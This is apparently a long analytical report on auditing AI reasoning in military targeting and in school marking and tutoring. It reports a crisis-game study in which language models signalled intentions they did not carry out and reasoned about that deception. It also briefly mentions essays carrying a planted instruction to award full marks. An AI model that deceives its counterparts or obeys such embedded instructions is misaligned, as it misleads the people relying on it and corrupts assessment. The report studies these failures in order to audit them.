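The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It doesn't list traceability or explainability among its requirements. But it does bar suppliers from being able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which could give an investigator a better chance of finding the version in use when the advice was given.

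The British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the five principles of JSP 936 in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024): human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The official definition of "understanding", reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles*, covers AI systems "and their outputs", which brings it closer than the American principle to a duty to explain an individual recommendation. But only "relevant individuals" need to understand the output, and only "appropriately". *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and describes practical difficulties in applying them.

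The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its logging, oversight and explanation duties, which will apply to a benefits office, therefore don't cover the warehouse list.

| Rule | What someone has to check | What it requires about explaining one strike |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 36 | Whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Nothing |
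| Protocol I, Article 57 | Whether each target is military, as far as feasible | Nothing explicit |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether a weapon system works in realistic conditions | Relevant personnel can audit and explain its technologies and data sources |
| NSPM-11 | Whether AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Nothing explicit |
| JSP 936 | Whether AI is reliable and lawful, among other things | Relevant people appropriately understand the output |
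| EU AI Act | Nothing, for purely military systems | Nothing |

Pentagon software teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test code, under guidance that took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The published rules on weapons contain no equally specific record-keeping requirement for target recommendations, though classified rules might.

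A September memo on anti-drone equipment requires a signed explanation from any official who rejects a request, and calls for legal reviews of such weapons within 10 days. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* mentions no such requirement for approvals. Explaining only rejections may suit defences against incoming drones, but a target list would need explanations for approvals instead, because approving a target can kill people.

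### What DARPA learned about explanations

The American military was interested in AI explanations before today's language models existed. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable AI. One of its problems involved an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's findings to pass on, and another involved people supervising autonomous machines. Research teams built systems that highlighted parts of an image, showed similar examples or gave reasons in words, and tested them on more than 10,000 people, mostly online.

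Gunning, Vorm and colleagues summarised the findings in a 2021 retrospective. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

If that held for targeting, explanations would be most useful for cases like the warehouse. But the later trial by Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model, so the benefit may not carry over to a new task. A commander with four minutes may also not be able to make the effort.

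### Language models in crisis games

Language models may also advise on plans, such as whether to answer a threat with a blockade. Researchers study this with simulated crises in which models play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment and a forecast of its opponent's behaviour. It then chose a public signal and an action, and the two didn't have to match.

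At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. The models sometimes signalled intentions that they didn't follow, and their written reasoning discussed the deception. The public signals alone would have misled a staff officer, so the reasoning was clearly useful in this experiment.

The reasoning may not have produced the actions. To test that, an auditor could change "the opponent will attack" to "the opponent will back down" in the forecast, let the model continue, and see whether it still escalates. In Payne's results, GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when there was a deadline. An auditor could therefore also run the same crisis with and without a deadline, then check whether the model's stated reasons include the deadline.

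The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) put 400 scenarios to seven models and varied a different detail, the country. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Because the benchmark counted choices, it can't show whether the models would have given the country as a reason. A planner reading advice that discusses deterrence and supply lines would want to know that naming a different country would have changed it.

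Both experiments used simplified games, and a model asked to act as a leader may behave differently from one that drafts options for a military staff. The results are more useful for deciding what an auditor should test than for predicting what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

### Secrecy, speed and an enemy who adapts

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these records secret. A record of the warehouse decision shows how sharp the drone's pictures are and what the army knows, and it could lead the enemy to an informant. It also shows what puts a building on the list. An enemy who learned that three green trucks make a building more likely to be listed could park real ammunition trucks indoors and leave decoys outside a hospital.

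Decoys can also make good test results obsolete. Suppose 40 of the 50 buildings with military trucks outside are depots. The enemy then parks dummy trucks outside 150 other buildings. The share that are depots falls from 80% to

$$\frac{40}{50 + 150} = 20\%,$$

although the classifier is as good as ever at recognising what looks like a military truck. Directive 3000.09 rightly calls for tests against opponents who take countermeasures, but testers can include only the countermeasures they think of.

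Representative cases are scarce. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, but an army may have photographs of only a few aid warehouses near a front line. The White House memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. A test range can supply more cases, but its designers may not think to include some, such as a charity with green lorries.

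Outcomes are a poor substitute for reasons when nobody can verify the outcomes. After a strike on a suspected ammunition depot, a satellite image may show that the missile destroyed the warehouse but not what was inside. A large second explosion would suggest ammunition, while its absence might mean that the enemy had moved the ammunition the day before. If the army records every destroyed building as a success, the software's record will look excellent. The army also learns little about real depots that the software left off the list. Results are often missing in targeting, which is a difficulty for some ethicists who question whether military AI has to be explainable, since the usual alternative is to judge a system by its results.

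The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to act. American doctrine now extends it further. Revised targeting principles from April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, envisage AI starting actions while people monitor them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document suggests fast wars and enemies' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. The document also warns that relying solely on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

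Speed is a weaker argument for skipping checks on buildings, which don't move. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, which 14 teams working around the clock could finish in a day. That is a lot of work, but reasonable for a large military, which could do much of it before a planned attack. The school in Minab had been visible in satellite images for years. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed the decisions to cut the staff who protect civilians and to order an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets.

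Reviewable reasons matter first to the people who could be hit by mistake, and to the families of those who were. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Any court that took up the question would need to know what information the planners had. Reviewable reasons also help prevent further mistakes. If the warehouse was listed because of a copied report, the army can search for other listed buildings whose two sources are really one. The army has a military interest in finding them too, because hitting a flour warehouse wastes a missile.

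### Reviewers with clearance and sealed records

A government could keep a record from the public but still show it to outside reviewers, by giving security clearance to people who don't answer to the commanders they review. In Britain, senior judges already review secret surveillance warrants before most of them take effect. Most targeting reviews would have to come later, but reviewers could check the software and the old database entries before an operation begins.

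Auditors would need to choose the cases themselves, including strikes that nobody has complained about, and rerun the programs with one source removed. They could then publish summary figures without revealing any sensor or informant, such as the share of buildings on the target list that depended on a single source or on information more than five years old. Readers could learn from those figures that the army had a problem, even if every building's location stayed secret.

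Giving reviewers security clearance has drawbacks. The government decides who gets it, reviewers may come to share the outlook of the people they work with, and families can't question evidence they aren't allowed to see. A reviewer with access only to the targeting database would have missed the analyst's note about Minab, so reviewers need access to other intelligence systems too.

A sealed record could protect the evidence until someone has grounds to open it. When the commander approved the strike, the software would send the record's hash to a court or inspector outside the command, while the record stayed classified. If a credible report of civilian deaths arrived, a cleared reviewer would open the record and check it against the hash. The record should also list the databases that the software searched and those it couldn't reach.

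Neither arrangement guarantees that the public learns anything. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times, and the Senate's draft is also meant to compel its release. Under the House wording, the 30 days don't start while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike, with an interim report due if the investigation wasn't finished, would be harder to postpone.

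## Auditing marks, feedback and tutoring in education

An auditor can usually see a pupil's essay, the marking criteria and the mark, and can ask a second teacher to mark the essay. That makes education easier to audit than military targeting, but marking, written feedback and tutoring need different tests. A mark has to follow from the criteria. Written feedback has to describe the essay accurately and shouldn't depend on irrelevant facts about the pupil. A tutor has to find out what the pupil has misunderstood, which the pupil often can't explain.

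### How markers' agreement is measured

Developers usually validate marking software by comparing its marks with people's. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading law exams, describes an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the kappa statistic that counts large disagreements more heavily (1 is again perfect agreement). Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, give the formula:

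$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got mark $i$ from the first marker and $j$ from the second, and $k$ is the number of possible marks. $E_{ij}$ is the expected number if the second marker's marks were randomly reassigned among the essays. The weight $w_{ij}$ is proportional to the square of the gap between the two marks, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one.

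In this invented example, a teacher marks ten essays on a scale of 1 to 4, and a program marks the same essays by word count alone. The program gives 1 for fewer than 150 words, 2 for 150 to 249, 3 for 250 to 399 and 4 for 400 or more.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90 | 130 | 170 | 220 | 270 | 280 | 310 | 350 | 380 | 450 |
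| Teacher's mark | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Program's mark | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two differ by one mark on essays E and I. Each difference has a weight of 1/9, so the observed total is 2/9. The expected total is 19/9, which gives

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{2/9}{19/9} = 1 - \frac{2}{19} \approx 0.89.$$

In a study by Hua and colleagues, two certified examiners and GPT-4o marked 30 emails written in Chinese by American students. The examiners' agreement with each other was 0.87, and GPT-4o's agreement with the two examiners was 0.86 and 0.90. A program that only counted words could reach similar figures, because pupils with more to say often write more, but it would undermark pupils who write concisely and overmark those who have learned to pad.

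*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) uses a ten-word spelling test to illustrate the general problem. Markers would agree on the score almost every time, but it would be a poor measure of how well a child writes.

Length does seem to influence the marks current models give. 24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, a Ukrainian news article, describes a Cambridge-led study in which versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models matched the lecturers' marks in 35% to 65% of cases. Unlike the lecturers, they gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. They also overmarked weak essays and undermarked strong ones, so they were least reliable near the boundaries between grades.

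### Changing one feature of an essay

To find out what a mark depends on, an auditor can run a perturbation test on the essay:

1. The software marks the original essay several times, since its marks may vary.
2. The auditor changes one feature, such as the evidence, and leaves everything else alone.
3. A teacher who doesn't know the purpose marks both versions and describes the difference, to confirm that the edit did what the auditor intended.
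4. The software marks the edited version as many times as the original.
5. The auditor compares the marks on each criterion, then the stated reasons.

The marking criteria determine how an essay should be marked. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes two criteria for the state's school essays. Idea Development covers evidence and organisation and is worth up to 4 or 5 points, depending on the pupil's grade level. Standard English Conventions is worth up to 3 points.

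| Edit | Idea Development | Standard English Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the quotation that supports the main claim | Should fall | Should stay the same |
| Put the sentences in random order | Should fall | Should stay the same |
| Change "we were" to "we was", as in some dialects | Should stay the same | May fall |
| Repeat a paragraph | Should not rise | Should stay the same |

The stated reason should change along with the mark. If the auditor deletes the quotation and the mark falls, the new reason should mention missing evidence. If the new reason is spelling instead, the software has applied the criterion but gave the wrong reason for the mark. If the reason mentions missing evidence but the mark doesn't change, that reason may have had no effect on the mark, or the scale may be too coarse to show the effect. Averaging over many essays helps to distinguish these explanations.

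This test doesn't require anyone to know an essay's true mark. Two teachers who disagree about whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 can still agree that removing its evidence makes it worse.

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) used eight such edits, including added spelling mistakes, simpler language and shuffled sentences, to test models that are now old. Smaller models trained to copy human marks responded to spelling and simpler language but were poor at detecting that a shuffled essay no longer made sense. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 also responded to organisation, although without extra training they agreed less with human markers. A school choosing by agreement alone could therefore have bought the system that was less sensitive to the argument.

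Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a newer marking system that uses GPT-5 models. A language model looks for relevant features in each answer, and a simple statistical formula turns them into a mark, so an auditor can see how much each feature counts. The system marks a test of skills such as teamwork, in which spelling isn't supposed to matter. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 short answers, which the system had originally given an average of 3.11 out of 5.

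| Edit | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Restate the scenario, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Corrupt 30% of the characters | 2.98 |

Padding an answer no longer raises its mark in this system. An earlier study of an older type of system found that repeating an answer raised its mark by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Adding the stock sentence still raised marks slightly and made them less spread out, so it may have helped weak answers most. A coaching company could teach such a sentence to every candidate. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, and they tested only its marks, not its reasons, so it would be worthwhile for outside researchers to repeat the study.

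An auditor can also keep the essay the same and vary the marking instructions. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the order of the criteria, which shouldn't affect a pupil's mark, and then reworded them. Marks tended to shift more with methods that fed the criteria directly to the model than with those that first converted them into a fixed specification.

Auditors need to test separately for deliberate cheating, for example by adding a sentence to an essay telling the model to award full marks. *SoK* concludes that no language model marking against a rubric is yet robust to manipulation. It still recommends marking against criteria stated in advance, because that gives an auditor something to check.

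### Do the reasons explain the mark?

Hua and colleagues compared the models' written reasons with those of one examiner. They turned each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with a maximum score of 1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when it gave the same mark as the examiner and 0.62 when the marks differed by one. The reasons given by OpenAI's o1 and GPT-3.5 were also at least as similar to the examiner's when the marks differed as when they matched.

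This suggests that a teacher couldn't use the reasons to tell which marks the examiner would dispute. But the measure is crude, since "the grammar is strong" and "the grammar is weak" use nearly the same words. There were also only 30 essays. Editing the essays would be a better test.

Other researchers use a second model to judge the reasons. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a small model to write reasons like a larger one's, then had GPT-4o compare 1,000 pairs of reasons. GPT-4o rated two-thirds of the small model's reasons at least as accurate as the larger model's. The paper concludes that the small model's reasons "accurately convey the reasoning behind essay scores". But GPT-4o, like the doctors who rated models' medical answers, saw only the text, so its ratings are at most evidence that the reasons are sound.

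Marks for separate criteria may also be less independent than they look. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the activations of 25 small open-weight models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese English test. They had another model damage one quality, such as grammar, in each of a set of good essays, then found the direction in the activations that separated the originals from the damaged versions. Two trained examiners correctly identified the damaged quality in all 104 edited essays, though this doesn't rule out other changes.

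The researchers then steered the models by adding these directions. If a model judged grammar separately, adding the "grammar" direction should have helped an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the "vocabulary" direction did. The matching direction helped by only 0.0074 points more, under 2% of its effect. The result was similar for the seven models that agreed best with human markers. Adding the "argument relevance" direction had no detectable effect on the score.

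Huang and colleagues measured only the overall score, which a push on vocabulary might raise even in a model with separate controls for each criterion. Human examiners also let a general impression affect their marks for separate criteria, which is called the halo effect. The models were small, hadn't been trained to follow instructions and mostly agreed poorly with people, so commercial systems may behave differently. Still, a school that receives separate marks for grammar and argument should test whether making an essay worse in one changes its mark for the other.

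### Feedback that depends on the pupil

An auditor can test written feedback by keeping the essay fixed and changing the description of the pupil. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Mei Tan and Lena Phalen at Stanford did this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They first gave four models the essays alone, then added random descriptions of the pupil, such as race, gender, disability or achievement level. In a third round, the only information they gave about the pupil was a name associated with a race or gender.

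The feedback changed with the description of the pupil. One essay received praise for a compelling argument and a suggestion to address counterarguments when its writer was described as high-achieving, but spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence when the writer was described as struggling.

Schools want some adaptation from such tools, and a pupil who is learning English may need help with capital letters. But a pupil who never hears about counterarguments gets less practice in making them, and there is no comparable reason to vary feedback by race. A teacher reading one set of comments is unlikely to notice the problem, because each comment may be true of the essay and the differences appear only when someone compares versions. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but none of the latest ones, so a school should repeat the comparison on the tool it uses.

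### Testing a tutor's diagnosis

A tutor has to work out why a pupil went wrong, and the same wrong answer can have different causes. Suppose a pupil writes that 52 − 37 = 25. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, or she may be borrowing a ten correctly but forgetting to reduce the tens column. The tutor can find out which by setting a second sum where the two mistakes give different answers.

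| Sum | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Forgets to reduce the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 − 28 | 36 | 44 | 46 |

In the 1970s, Brown and Burton used a program called BUGGY to represent such mistakes as faulty versions of the correct procedure, which made a diagnosis testable because it predicted the pupil's next wrong answer. An auditor can test a language model the same way:

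1. Teachers establish the misconceptions of a group of pupils by giving them many sums and asking how they worked them out.
2. The auditor shows the tutor only the first wrong answer. A good tutor asks for more working or sets another sum before it settles on a cause.
3. The auditor adds the pupil's answer to the second sum, and asks the tutor to name the misconception and predict the answer to a third.
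4. The auditor compares the prediction with what the pupil actually writes.
5. The auditor changes the second answer from 44 to 46 and reruns the conversation. Both the diagnosis and the help should change.

The last step is necessary because a tutor may name the right misconception and then give everyone the same lesson on borrowing.

Published evaluations rarely test whether an AI tutor has identified the misconception behind a pupil's mistake. In a 2025 competition organised by Kochmar and colleagues, teams built programs to judge AI tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. The programs judged whether a reply recognised the mistake, located it, gave guidance and offered a next step, none of which requires identifying the misconception. Even so, the best F1 scores were only 0.72 for recognising a mistake and 0.58 for guidance, so schools can't yet leave the judging to software.

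The best recent evidence comes from measuring what pupils learn. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi describe a randomised trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the model drafted and approved 76.4% with tiny edits or none. Pupils who worked with the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who worked with human tutors alone.

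The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, the developers ran it, and human tutors corrected the rest of the messages before pupils saw them. The result also doesn't show how often the model diagnosed a misconception correctly, since clear general teaching could produce the same gain.

### Errors in real exams

In 2025, a fault in Massachusetts gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong score. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell found it in July, when she or he compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who marked it again gave it 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays. (The state's statement that this affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts doesn't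 fit its own total, which comes to nearly ten essays per district.)

People also scored 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random and included essays scored after the fault began, it should have contained about 140 of those with faulty scores. But these made up only 0.2% of all essays, so they would barely have moved an average such as kappa. A better check would be to have someone read the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine scores. The teacher could catch the error only because the state released scores early and let schools see the essays.

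In Texas, schools have to request rescoring. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers this spring, up from 21,620 the year before. Human markers raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores, and people the rest.

These figures can't establish an error rate for either, because schools chose which answers to challenge and nobody rescored the others. A pupil's chance of a correction also depends on whether someone at the school reads her answer. Rescoring a random sample of unchallenged answers would show how many errors go unchallenged. State officials stress that the Texas software isn't generative AI. It learned from answers that people had already scored, and is meant to give the same scores they would.

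A smaller audit also found the cause of the grading errors. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) examined 41 attempts at an exam that students took by chatting with a language model. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 regrade the transcripts, and its grades differed systematically from the originals. But Claude had read each transcript whole, while the original system had graded turn by turn, so either the model or the method could explain the difference. The researchers then had the original model, GPT-5.2, regrade whole transcripts too, and found that the method was responsible. Grading turn by turn had given the top grade too easily, apparently because it gave students too much credit for points prompted by detailed follow-up questions.

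### What the rules require

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists four educational uses as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using the results to steer a pupil's learning, so this category could cover tutoring software that chooses the next lesson from a pupil's answers, as well as software that marks exams. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that only comments on drafts. The duties for high-risk systems in education don't apply until December 2027, but the Act already bans software that infers pupils' emotions in school, except for medical or safety reasons.

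Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in 2024 that AI can't be the only marker of a student's work in regulated qualifications, because the rules require human judgement, but that it may have a role in checking human marking. The Department for Education's 2025 training materials allow teachers to use AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, if they check the results. Neither position includes a test for whether the reasons an AI gives for a mark are the ones that produced it.

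American states choose how to score their tests, so Massachusetts and Texas have different checks. The federal Department of Education told schools in July 2025 that they may spend federal grants on AI, including tutoring, if they follow existing law. It wants educators to lead the use of AI and schools to be open with parents about it. Federal privacy law lets parents inspect their child's education records.

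### England's grades in 2020

Ofqual's experience in 2020 shows that people may reject a method even when they can read exactly how it works. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, and Ofqual used a statistical formula to decide what share of a school's pupils should get each grade. In simplified form, the share for grade $k$ was

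$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

Here $C_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The share expected from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils is $q_k$, the share expected from those of their predecessors is $p_k$, and $r$ is the proportion of this year's pupils with such results on file. The program then assigned the grades in rank order. It did not use teachers' submitted grades for large classes but kept them for very small ones, which were more common in private schools.

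Suppose nobody at a school had achieved an A* in a subject for three years, and this year's pupils had the same earlier results as their predecessors. Then $P_k$ for an A* is zero, and no pupil can get one, however good her work is.

Ofqual published the method in a 319-page report on results day, 13 August. The program had lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted. Four days later, after protests, the government let pupils keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

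An auditor could have recalculated every grade and found that the published explanation matched how the grades were calculated. Pupils objected to the rule itself, which limited their grades according to what others at their school had achieved. A school or exam board should therefore show pupils and teachers worked examples before it uses a system, while there is still time to change the rule.

### A proposed standard

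In *TEAS*, Syed (2026) proposes a Trusted Educational AI Standard with four requirements. A system must trace its content to approved sources, explain core knowledge consistently, let institutions inspect it independently, and teach in a way that makes pupils think. It must meet all four, so accurate citations can't compensate for giving pupils the answers. This is a sensible list for a school to take to a supplier, particularly the requirement for independent inspection. But Syed acknowledges that the standard doesn't yet define how to measure compliance.

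His evidence is weak. He gave an 8-billion-parameter model a document on optimisation and a structured list of its symbols and equations, then compared it with larger models on five questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers without being told which model had written them. The small model scored 13.8 out of 15, and the best larger model in the main comparison scored 12.4.

Most of that gap comes from the scoring. Full marks for citations required the identification codes in the structured list, which only the small model had received. Without the citation criterion, the scores are 10.8 and 10.4 out of 12. The codes also made the small model's answers easy to recognise, so the judging wasn't fully blind. Syed didn't test the small model without the list, so the experiment can't show how much the list helped. He also founded the company whose tool produced the list.

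All five questions in the experiment asked for an explanation of the material, so it involved no pupils and no misconceptions. Syed also counts a field in which the model writes its "thinking process" as evidence that institutions can audit it. A school would have to test that field like any other written reasoning.

He observed that a 120-billion-parameter model often asked the pupil a question and then answered it in the same message. Anyone checking only whether a tutor asks questions would have given the model credit for asking.

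### What makes these audits hard for schools

Teachers disagree about marks, so a difference between the software and one teacher doesn't prove that the software is wrong. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the two researchers independently regraded ten transcripts and differed by two grades on one of them, mainly because one was stricter about crediting only knowledge the student had volunteered. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also notes how hard it is to define a single correct mark for an essay. An auditor should have several teachers mark the same work, and should report how far the software's marks fall outside the teachers' range.

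Privacy limits what a school can send to a supplier. An essay about a difficult year may describe a parent's illness or a divorce, and those details remain after the child's name is removed. As with patient records, a school can run an open-weight model itself or use invented essays, though essays written by teachers may lack the mistakes real children make. The school could add a few real essays with the families' permission.

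Suppliers may not explain how their systems work. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reports that New Hampshire temporarily returned to human marking because its automated system hadn't been trained on new essay questions. The testing company, Cambium, referred questions about its scoring process to the state. Auditors can run edit tests without knowing how a system works, but they need permission to submit test essays. Schools and states should write that permission into their contracts.

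Few schools employ anyone who can design an audit. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes software that could help. After one model has marked the answers to a question, a second sorts them into small groups and looks for marks that don't fit the criteria or similar answers that got different marks. It then regroups the answers, repeats the comparison and gives the teacher a list with the most serious cases first. This saves time, but the second model may miss the same things as the first. A teacher can also learn a lot by deleting the evidence from five essays and having the software mark them again, and can leave the larger tests to an exam board or group of schools.

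The effects on learning appear late and can contradict the early results. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions a success. To find out what pupils have learned, a school has to test them without the tutor, preferably weeks later, and record which version they used.
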